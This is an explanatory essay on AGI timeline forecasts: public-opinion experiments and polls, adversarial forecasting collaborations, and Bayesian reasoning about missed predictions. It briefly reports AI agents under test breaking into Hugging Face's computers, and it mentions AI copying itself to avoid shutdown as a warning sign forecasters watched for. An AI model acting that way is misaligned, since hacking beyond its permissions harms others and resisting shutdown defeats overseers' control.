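Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have had an effect because it seemed more credible than a claim that AI would replace workers within two years. They did not test this, and there are other explanations, including chance. Even if none of the three forecasts had any real effect, there would be up to a 14% chance that at least one would appear to have a statistically significant effect on worry.

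The result also doesn't show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast did. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a forecast had to shift the average answer by about 0.11 standard deviations to be statistically significant. To use invented numbers, if the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast raised it by 0.09, only the first effect would be significant, although the effects would be nearly the same. The experiment was large enough to detect a big difference between the dates, but it could easily have missed a small one.

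Participants' worry about 2060 is odd if they took the dates literally, because someone who was 45 in 2024 will be 81 by then and has little reason to fear for their job. They may have been thinking of their children, or they may have paid little attention to the year and reacted to the news that experts expected AI to replace teachers and nurses. Inattention to the year would explain why the forecasts raised concern when Menon and Zhang combined them.

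Participants also don't seem to have adopted the dates they read. Their estimates of when AI would take over jobs hardly changed, and Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". This limits what the experiment can show about fear. If people had believed the 2026 date and stayed calm, that would suggest timelines don't matter much to them. But if they never believed it, a more convincing date might still alarm them.

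The forecasts came from unnamed experts, so the experiment can't show whether people would react differently to Sam Altman or a university professor. Participants also read only one short text, while people who follow the news hear similar claims repeatedly. And the forecasts were about AI replacing workers, which could happen without AGI.

The 2026 forecast expires at the end of December. Menon and Zhang know which participants read it, so a second survey in 2027 could test whether a missed forecast makes people trust the next one less. However, most participants would probably have forgotten a paragraph they read three years earlier.

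In an earlier experiment, part of their 2018 survey, Zhang and Allan Dafoe varied the time frame of a question instead of telling people what experts expected. They asked Americans whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. Some respondents were asked about the next 10, 20 or 50 years, and others were given no time frame. GovAI's *Trend across time* reports that more people disagreed than agreed, about a quarter in each group did not know, and the time frame seemed to make only a slight difference. Many people probably answer such questions from a general feeling about AI and jobs, which a time frame does little to change.

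### Warnings without a date

Other experiments have tested warnings about AI without varying when the danger would arrive. The largest, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), recruited 10,800 people, mostly Americans, for three online studies between February and June 2024. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

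Reading five headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, but the effects were small even immediately afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, which the third study also used, it rose by 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range. This last increase was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

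Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, as Bender and Hanna argue. They found no consistent sign of it. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of 10, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The larger third study found no such drop. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. Talk of catastrophe could still distract journalists or lawmakers, whom the studies did not examine.

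Participants in these studies were not asked about timelines directly, but they did rate how likely each outcome was within the next ten years. In the text of their article, Hoes and Gilardi report the catastrophe headlines' effect on this rating only for present harms, and it was not significant after correction. The experiments therefore show that a few headlines can make AI seem somewhat more dangerous, but they don't establish that headlines make the danger seem nearer.

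*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public action. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages raise more concern when they describe harms closer to people's own lives, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, so they have an interest in finding messages that work, but also a reason to want accurate results.

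One obstacle may be exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling. This could help explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's public sample expected AI to take until 2037 to get from three-hour software tasks to eight-hour ones. People with this bias could accept everything a forecaster tells them about recent progress and still not expect AGI soon.

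A conversation may change people's minds more than a headline does, at least among those new to the subject. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why he thinks advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed counterarguments with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

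About 180 people attended the event, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after it. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if companies could develop it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges such as 40–60%. Most (61%) chose the same range both times, and the average estimate rose by only about six percentage points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because the median moved up by only one range.

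People who had heard little about the subject changed their minds most. Nine of these 15 people raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This pattern makes sense because newcomers had more to learn, but they may also have felt more pressure to agree with the speaker.

The audience was not typical of the public, since 93% already agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no comparison group and did not test whether the changes lasted, and one of its two authors had given the talk. Kestin and Soares also did not ask anyone when they expected superhuman AI, so the audience may have become more worried without changing their timelines.

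### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether long discussions bring well-informed people's views closer together, and both times the two sides stayed far apart. This suggests that a lack of time or knowledge is not the only reason people ignore forecasts.

From June to October 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together superforecasters and experts on several dangers to humanity. The AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century much higher than the superforecasters did. The institute rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, so they disagreed mostly about what would come after.

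Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought the participants might not have had enough time. He wrote that many had never encountered arguments about extinction from AI and that they had a dozen other questions to discuss. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the institute's next project, which concentrated on AI alone. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

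In April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking online. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. At the start, the median skeptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization) by 2100. The median worried participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%.

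Nearly all the movement in percentage points came from the worried group, but each group's median moved by a fifth of its original value. The worried group's median probability was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and about 170 times theirs at the end.

Arguments explain only part of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of agreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

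Both groups thought AGI was likely to arrive this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed much more about what would follow. When asked when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future, the median worried participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from the idea that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct.

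Convincing someone with the skeptics' view that AGI will arrive in 2030 instead of 2050 would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

Theoretical arguments seldom convinced the skeptics, but they said evidence that AI could do dangerous things might change their minds. The groups looked for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together, and one of the best was METR or a similar organization finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this would happen would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worried participant only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

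They also give an example of how much one event might move a skeptic who starts at 1% and thinks the event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the skeptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.41%. Even the higher estimate is far below the worried group's.

People in each group also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect their peers to change their minds only after learning something important. But a group whose members are all waiting for one another may change slowly.

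The AI forecasters do not look especially stubborn compared with other scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. One said that each theory had "evolved a bit". Scholars seldom gave up their original theory, though many came away with a more nuanced view.

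### Nine months of progress

Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts moved closer together when the Forecasting Research Institute simply waited nine months and asked again. In summer 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel how much AI would affect society by 2040. Panelists answered using the Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The changes below are based on people who answered both times.

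| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The difference between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 over nine months. The change may not be due to AI progress alone, because the panelists also kept reading other people's forecasts during that time. It is also hard to compare with the earlier eight weeks of argument, which failed to bring the two groups closer. A question about AI's overall effect on society is much less divisive than one about extinction, and superforecasters had often agreed with experts about the near future anyway.

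Of the 264 experts and superforecasters on the panel who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a level, and 11% (29 people) fell by more than a level. Chance could easily produce the difference between the last two groups. One level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so someone could change their mind considerably and still be in the 74%.

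The outcomes panelists considered most likely suggest a clearer change. The share of experts who chose a level comparable to electricity rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from the level of credit cards to that of electricity.

The public's average barely changed over the same nine months, despite the progress in AI. Many people probably saw less of that progress, because most don't read benchmark results or use AI to write software.

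Over a longer period, the public has noticed some improvement. Gallup asked Americans in 2023 and again in 2026 whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. The share who said AI was worse fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of the shift was to "about as well", and Americans still rated AI as worse than people at every task included in both surveys.

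Those are small changes for three years in which AI went from writing short pieces of code to writing most of Anthropic's code. People can evidently notice that AI is moving fast, as a slight majority did in the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, without concluding that it is good at a particular job. Three years of visible improvement changed their ratings by seven points at most, so a paragraph about 2026 unsurprisingly had little effect.

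### Why did fear grow in 2026?

Americans have become more negative about AI faster than they have become impressed by its abilities. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share who said more harm rose from 44% to 55%, while the share who said more good fell from 38% to 34%. The share with no answer fell by seven points, so many of the new pessimists may have been undecided before.

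Shorter timelines probably did not cause this rise. *AI 2027* came out in the same month as the first poll. Over the following months, its authors moved their dates later, which newspapers reported as a delay. Musk and other company leaders kept naming early dates, but they had been doing so before April 2025.

Worry about jobs is a more likely cause. In August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports that about half were worried about their own household in June 2026, while 37% were not worried at all. People often expect a problem to affect others more than themselves, so the lower second figure doesn't mean that fear had fallen. The June poll followed a wave of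 layoffs at large companies that were investing in AI, including Intuit, a software firm that was cutting 17% of its staff.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and others published reports on the attack in late August. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and Altman agreed that this was necessary. Politico's pollsters began interviewing people the next day, and 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

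In May 2023, nearly the same share of Americans already believed that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), so the attack or the companies' warnings may not be what frightened people.

| Date | Poll | What respondents said |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Reuters/Ipsos | 61% believed AI could threaten civilization |
| April 2025 | Quinnipiac | 44% expected more harm than good in daily life |
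| August 2025 | Reuters/Ipsos | 67% expected consequences that people could not control |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac | 55% expected more harm than good in daily life |
| June 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | About half feared that AI would cost someone in their household a job |
| September 2026 | Politico | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival |

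Only the two Quinnipiac polls about daily life asked the same question, and both took place before the summer. The other polls worded their questions differently, which can affect the results as much as a change in opinion. Someone who is concerned that AI could threaten human survival but thinks the risk is small would count toward Quinnipiac's 73% but not Politico's 63%. These two September polls differ by ten points, almost as much as the apparent 12-point rise from the May 2023 figure to Quinnipiac's.

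Even asking the same question again would not separate the possible causes, because they all came within a few months. By mid-September, Americans had heard about layoffs, a hacking attack by AI agents, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls from company leaders to slow down. Everyone lived through the same news, so there is no comparison group like the one in Menon and Zhang's experiment. Comparing people who had heard about the attack with those who had not would help only a little, because people who follow AI news differ from others in many ways.

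Forecasts and events are also hard to tell apart. When Amodei calls for slower progress, he is predicting that AI will soon become more dangerous, but he is also doing something newsworthy that could cost his company money. Someone who became more worried after reading about his call might have found the prediction convincing or been surprised that the head of an AI company wanted to slow down.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, more Americans worried mainly about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. This is slight evidence against the hacking attack as the main cause, because if the attack had frightened people most, they would perhaps have worried more about AI acting on its own. But without answers to the same question from June, nobody can tell whether that worry had grown sharply over the summer.

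Greater fear doesn't necessarily mean that people expect AGI sooner. To find out whether the summer's events changed people's timelines, pollsters would have needed to ask the same people when they expected AGI, first in June and again after each major event. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest, since it surveys the same people repeatedly, but its comparison ends in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

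## How much should a missed forecast lower trust?

After a missed forecast, a forecaster who was confident should lose most of their credibility, while one who was cautious should lose very little. The size of the loss should depend on how likely the miss was if the forecaster is reliable, compared with how likely it was if they are not. A miss is also much better evidence about the person who made the forecast than about other people in the field, and it is only weak evidence that AGI is far away.

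### A bold source and a hedged one

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much evidence should change a belief. After a missed forecast, the odds that the source is reliable equal the earlier odds multiplied by the chance that a reliable source would have missed, divided by the chance that an unreliable one would have.

Suppose a listener starts with even odds that a bold source, one that makes flat predictions such as "AGI will arrive by the end of 2027", is reliable. Suppose also that a reliable source's predictions miss 20% of the time and an unreliable source's miss 90% of the time. After a miss, the listener multiplies the even odds by 20/90, which gives odds of about 0.22 to 1, or an 18% chance that the source is reliable. A second miss lowers this to about 5%.

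A hedged source instead gives the event a 20% chance. If the source is reliable, that figure is correct and the event fails to happen 80% of the time. If it is unreliable, the true chance is 2% and the event fails to happen 98% of the time. After a miss, the listener multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by 80/98, which leaves a 45% chance that it is. The hedged source would need eight such misses before the listener trusted it less than the bold source after one.

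| | Before any miss | After one miss | After two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bold source is reliable | 50% | 18% | 5% |
| Chance that its next prediction comes true | 45% | 23% | 13% |
| Chance that the hedged source is reliable | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Chance of the next event it gives 20% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for AGI forecasters. The calculation also treats the misses as independent, so a reliable source that has missed once is no more likely to miss again.

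The chance that the bold source's next prediction comes true (second row of the table) never falls below 10%, however often the source misses, because even an unreliable source is right that often. A listener who stops believing a forecaster should therefore return to the estimate they would have made without the forecaster, and go no lower.

A person's initial trust in a source matters as much as the miss. Someone who was 90% sure that the bold source was reliable should still be 67% sure after one miss, while someone who started at 20% should fall to 5%. Both have reasoned correctly, even though they still disagree. Most Americans already have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so a missed date should lower their trust by fewer percentage points than an admirer's.

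A missed forecast should also lower trust more when it was made with more confidence. If a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a source is reliable, meaning that its 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time and its 90% forecasts 90% of the time, and that an unreliable source's forecasts come true only 10% of the time, then a failed 60% forecast should lower that chance to 31%. A failed 90% forecast should lower it to 10%.

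Hedging also protects forecasters who don't deserve it. Someone who knows nothing about AI can give every alarming event a 20% chance. After ten misses in a row, a listener who started out 50% confident that this person was reliable should still be 12% confident. The best way to expose such a forecaster is to score many short-term predictions.

Listeners should also compare a missed forecast with what other people predicted. Amodei's forecast about code failed, but he still deserves more trust on that subject than someone who expected little to change.

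### Why a date can move without an error

A forecaster's median date for AGI moves later as years pass without it. For example, a forecaster who is certain that AGI will arrive within ten years and considers each year equally likely has a median at the end of year 5. If two years pass without AGI, eight equally likely years remain, and the median moves to the end of year 6.

The median date is now a year later, but the median wait has fallen from five years to four since the forecaster began, and the chance of AGI in the coming year has risen from 10% to 12.5%.

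Real forecasters also have to allow for AGI not arriving in the period at all. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) worked out how a person's hopes change in such a case. They imagine someone looking for a letter that has an 80% chance of being in a desk with eight drawers, and is equally likely to be in any of them. Each drawer therefore starts with a 10% chance of holding the letter, and there is a 20% chance that it is elsewhere in the office.

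After four empty drawers, the remaining four still have 40 percentage points of the original probability, and the rest of the office has 20. The chance the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 40/60, or 67%, but the chance it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 10/60, or 17%. After seven empty drawers, both chances are 33%.

As years pass without AGI, a forecaster can become less confident that it will arrive this decade and also think it more likely than before to arrive next year. Both changes follow from the original forecast, but the rise in the short-term chance depends on the forecaster having set an end date. A forecaster who keeps postponing that date never has to admit that the forecast was wrong.

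Readers can therefore use the original forecast to check a later revision. In the ten-year example, two years without AGI justify a one-year move, so a forecaster who moved the date by five years would have to give another reason. In the seven months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2028 to 2030. Seven months without AGI would justify a much smaller move, so most of this one was a real change of mind.

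A predicted date can keep moving later forever without any single revision being a mistake. Someone who thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always put their median arrival date about 20 years away. After enough years without AGI, though, this forecaster should begin to doubt the 3.4% estimate.

### When waiting is evidence

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to update the estimated chance of an event as years pass without it. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and starts from the assumption that every chance between 0 and 100% is equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2), which is the success rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record.

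AI researchers held their first major workshop in 1956, and 70 years have passed since then without AGI. The rule therefore gives a 1/72 chance, or about 1.4%, of AGI in the next year, and about a 12% chance in the next ten.

But the rule starts out far too optimistic. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which is bolder than anything Simon predicted. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule typically overestimates the chance of unprecedented events for this reason. Its early estimates also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year figure would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. After 70 years, though, the length of a trial hardly affects the result.

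In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson replaced the 50% with a more realistic starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* failures the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*). A larger *v* means each failure lowers the estimate less. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the chance starts at 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10.

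Davidson mostly sets *v* to 1, and his central estimate for the first year is 1/300. He bases that estimate on comparisons with other achievements, including 11 ambitious scientific and technological goals that took a median of 75 years. He considers all of these comparisons fairly weak and would accept anything from 1/1000 to 1/100.

With the central estimate, 70 years without AGI lower the chance of it arriving in the next year from 1/300 to 1/370, or from 0.33% to 0.27%. The drop is only about a fifth because someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be surprised that it has not arrived. The result is lower than Laplace's 1.4% almost entirely because Davidson started with a lower probability. He concludes that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence against its arrival by 2036.

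One objection to both calculations is that the years were not alike. In 1960 a handful of researchers shared a few slow computers, while companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. If the chance of success depends on effort or computing power, a failure in 1960 is weak evidence about 2027.

Davidson partly answers this by redefining a trial as either a 1% increase in all the research done so far or a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. A year in which that computing power doubles counts as about 70 trials. Using what was known at the end of 2020, Davidson got a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted calendar years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power. His overall estimate, which also allowed for the possibility that nobody can build AGI, was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

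The method still relies on invented trials. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argues that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial" for AGI, let alone its probability, and calls that part of the method useless. That seems too harsh, since the method at least shows how much of a person's pessimism comes from the long wait and how much from their prior assumptions. But the first-trial probability matters more than any other input, and the evidence for it is poor.

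Both methods also ignore what AI can do. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* notes that Laplace used his rule to calculate the odds of the sun rising tomorrow from 5,000 years of daily sunrises. Anyone who understands why the sun rises has much better evidence than the count. In 2021 Davidson thought that ignoring AI's abilities made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. In 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low. Someone who knows only the dates of failed forecasts can reasonably start from Laplace or Davidson, but anyone with evidence about current systems should give it much more weight.

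### "They were wrong before"

Many people go further and treat earlier misses as a reason to dismiss new warnings. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) opens with a list of predicted catastrophes, including nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, that ends with AI. The blogger algon33, in *The Doomers Were Right*, describes a version that goes back to Socrates's warning that books would ruin people's memories. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has compared fears of AI doom to old fears about coffee. These examples concern disasters, but people use the same argument against AGI dates.

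Scott Alexander criticized the coffee comparison in 2024, arguing that people have also worried about things that did happen and failed to worry about things that killed many people, such as tobacco and leaded gasoline. One false alarm shows only that false alarms happen, which everyone already knew. To use it to dismiss worries about AI, a critic would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done this or perhaps could. He added that the fear of coffee wasn't foolish, since kings worried that coffeehouses would breed revolution and people did use them to organize revolutions.

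Alexander also found his own side making the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell often tells how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong to call something impossible. But it is no better as evidence that AGI is coming than the coffee example is as evidence that AI is safe, because both were picked to fit the speaker's conclusion.

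We can only observe failed predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to record a correct one. The record of smaller disasters is therefore more informative. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Safety Arguments*, Malcolm and Simone Collins ask what accurate doom predictions have had in common, and what inaccurate ones have. This is a better approach than citing past fears about coffee, but there are few cases, and people who already know which predictions failed can easily find a pattern.

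The best argument for judging experts by their track records is that most people have little else to go on. A voter cannot check METR's measurements or judge whether AI will soon automate its own research, but can find out whether a speaker's earlier predictions came true. Alexander's criticism applies to examples picked to make a point, not to a complete record.

A few people have tried to compile a record of someone's predictions. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, gathered Elon Musk's, leaving out trivial ones and those he could easily make come true himself. In *Predictions Scorecard*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks grades his own predictions, which have dates such as "by 2018" or no earlier than 2020. He uses different colors for predictions that were entirely accurate, too pessimistic, and too optimistic, so readers can see which way he tends to err, unlike with a list of famous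 failures.

A forecasting record is most informative about the person who made it. Musk's repeated misses are a good reason to discount his next date, but a much weaker reason to discount Lifland's, because Lifland uses different methods. Simon's errors are an even weaker reason to distrust anyone working today, although they are some evidence that the timing of AGI is hard to predict.

The field's forecasts have not been consistently too early or too late. Most forecasts in Michie's 1972 survey were too early, but someone who relied only on recent surveys of researchers might conclude that the field is too cautious.

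Listeners also need to know whether several missed forecasts had the same source. Suppose five forecasters predict AGI by 2027 by extrapolating the same graph, and all are wrong. A listener who counted five independent misses would lower the chance that their shared method is reliable from 50% to about 0.05%. But if the graph was the only source of all five predictions, they should count as one miss, and the chance should fall only to 18%.

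The same applies to one speaker who makes the same mistake twice. Suppose both of the bold source's predictions relied on the same wrong assumption, so that a reliable source that had missed once would miss again 80% of the time. The second miss would then lower the chance that the source is reliable from 18% to about 16%, instead of to 5%. The shared assumption excuses the second miss only if the source didn't have time to notice the error. A forecaster who sees one date fail and then bases another on the same assumption gives listeners a separate reason to distrust them.

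Pointing out that experts were wrong before is therefore a much better argument when the critic identifies the mistake and shows that someone is repeating it. Naam's complaint that today's forecasters rely on tidy benchmark tasks fits this description, because the founders of AI also expected too much from early successes. He may be wrong, but anyone can test his criticism against AI's progress at real work.

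### Precaution without trust

A person can distrust a forecast and still have good reason to prepare. After two misses, the bold source in the first example has only a 5% chance of being reliable, yet its next prediction has a 13% chance of coming true. Suppose that prediction is of a disaster that would do $20 billion of harm, and a precaution would prevent all of it. The precaution would save about $2.6 billion on average, so it would be worth taking if it cost $1 billion but not if it cost $5 billion.

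Falling trust should therefore rule out the most expensive precautions first. Better security at AI companies or safety tests for new models could be worthwhile even if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, while halting the industry would require much more confidence. Nearly three-quarters of the 13% comes from the 10% chance that the prediction comes true even if the source is unreliable, so the main justification for the precaution is the listener's own estimate of the danger.

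Alexander makes a related argument in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that nobody knows whether 100 mg is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then gives the same warning about 250 mg and 500 mg, and each time the patient is fine. By now the patient thinks the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that each dose might kill, so surviving the earlier doses did not prove the doctor wrong.

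If a theory predicts only a small risk each time, a few safe outcomes are little evidence against it. Alexander compares a theory that gives a disaster a 2% chance at each step with one that gives it no chance. If the two start out equally likely, three steps without a disaster lower the probability of the first only from 50% to 48.5%. He thinks people made the same mistake as the patient when they argued, in the debate over a California bill on safety testing for the largest AI models, that earlier and smaller models had turned out to be safe.

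The obvious objection is that this reasoning would justify heeding any alarm. Anyone can say a disaster might happen this time, and if the disaster is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify almost any precaution.

Alexander imagines a woman called Penny Panic, who warns before every American election that the Republicans will end democracy if they win. He expects AI to become more dangerous as it grows more powerful, as a drug does when the dose rises, but there is no reason to think that a coup becomes more likely with every election. Listeners should therefore keep their own estimate unless they learn something new, and quickly stop trusting Penny if she claims to be nearly certain.

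He gives an example of how quickly trust should fall. A listener who thinks the chance of a coup is 0.00001% per term meets Penny, who says it is 90%. The listener thinks the two of them are equally likely to be right, so the listener's estimate rises to 45%. After three terms without a coup, it should fall to 0.09%.

This only partly answers the objection. An estimate of 0.09% is still 9,000 times the listener's original one, and could seem to justify drastic action if the disaster is bad enough. Three more quiet terms would bring the estimate down to about 0.0001%, but a forecaster who claimed only a 2% chance would lose trust far more slowly. The listener's real mistake was giving Penny even odds without asking what she knew. Precautions also compete for money and attention, and some create their own dangers, so nobody can act on every alarm that has a small chance of being right.

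Alexander's distinction between AI and elections also assumes part of what skeptics dispute. He says it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists by 2500. Many skeptics would agree, but expecting the danger by 2500 doesn't help a government decide what to do in 2027. It needs an estimate for the next few years and for how long preparations would take. If it could prepare within months of a clear sign of danger, it could wait for the sign, but if preparing would take five years, it would have to start while the forecasters might still be wrong.
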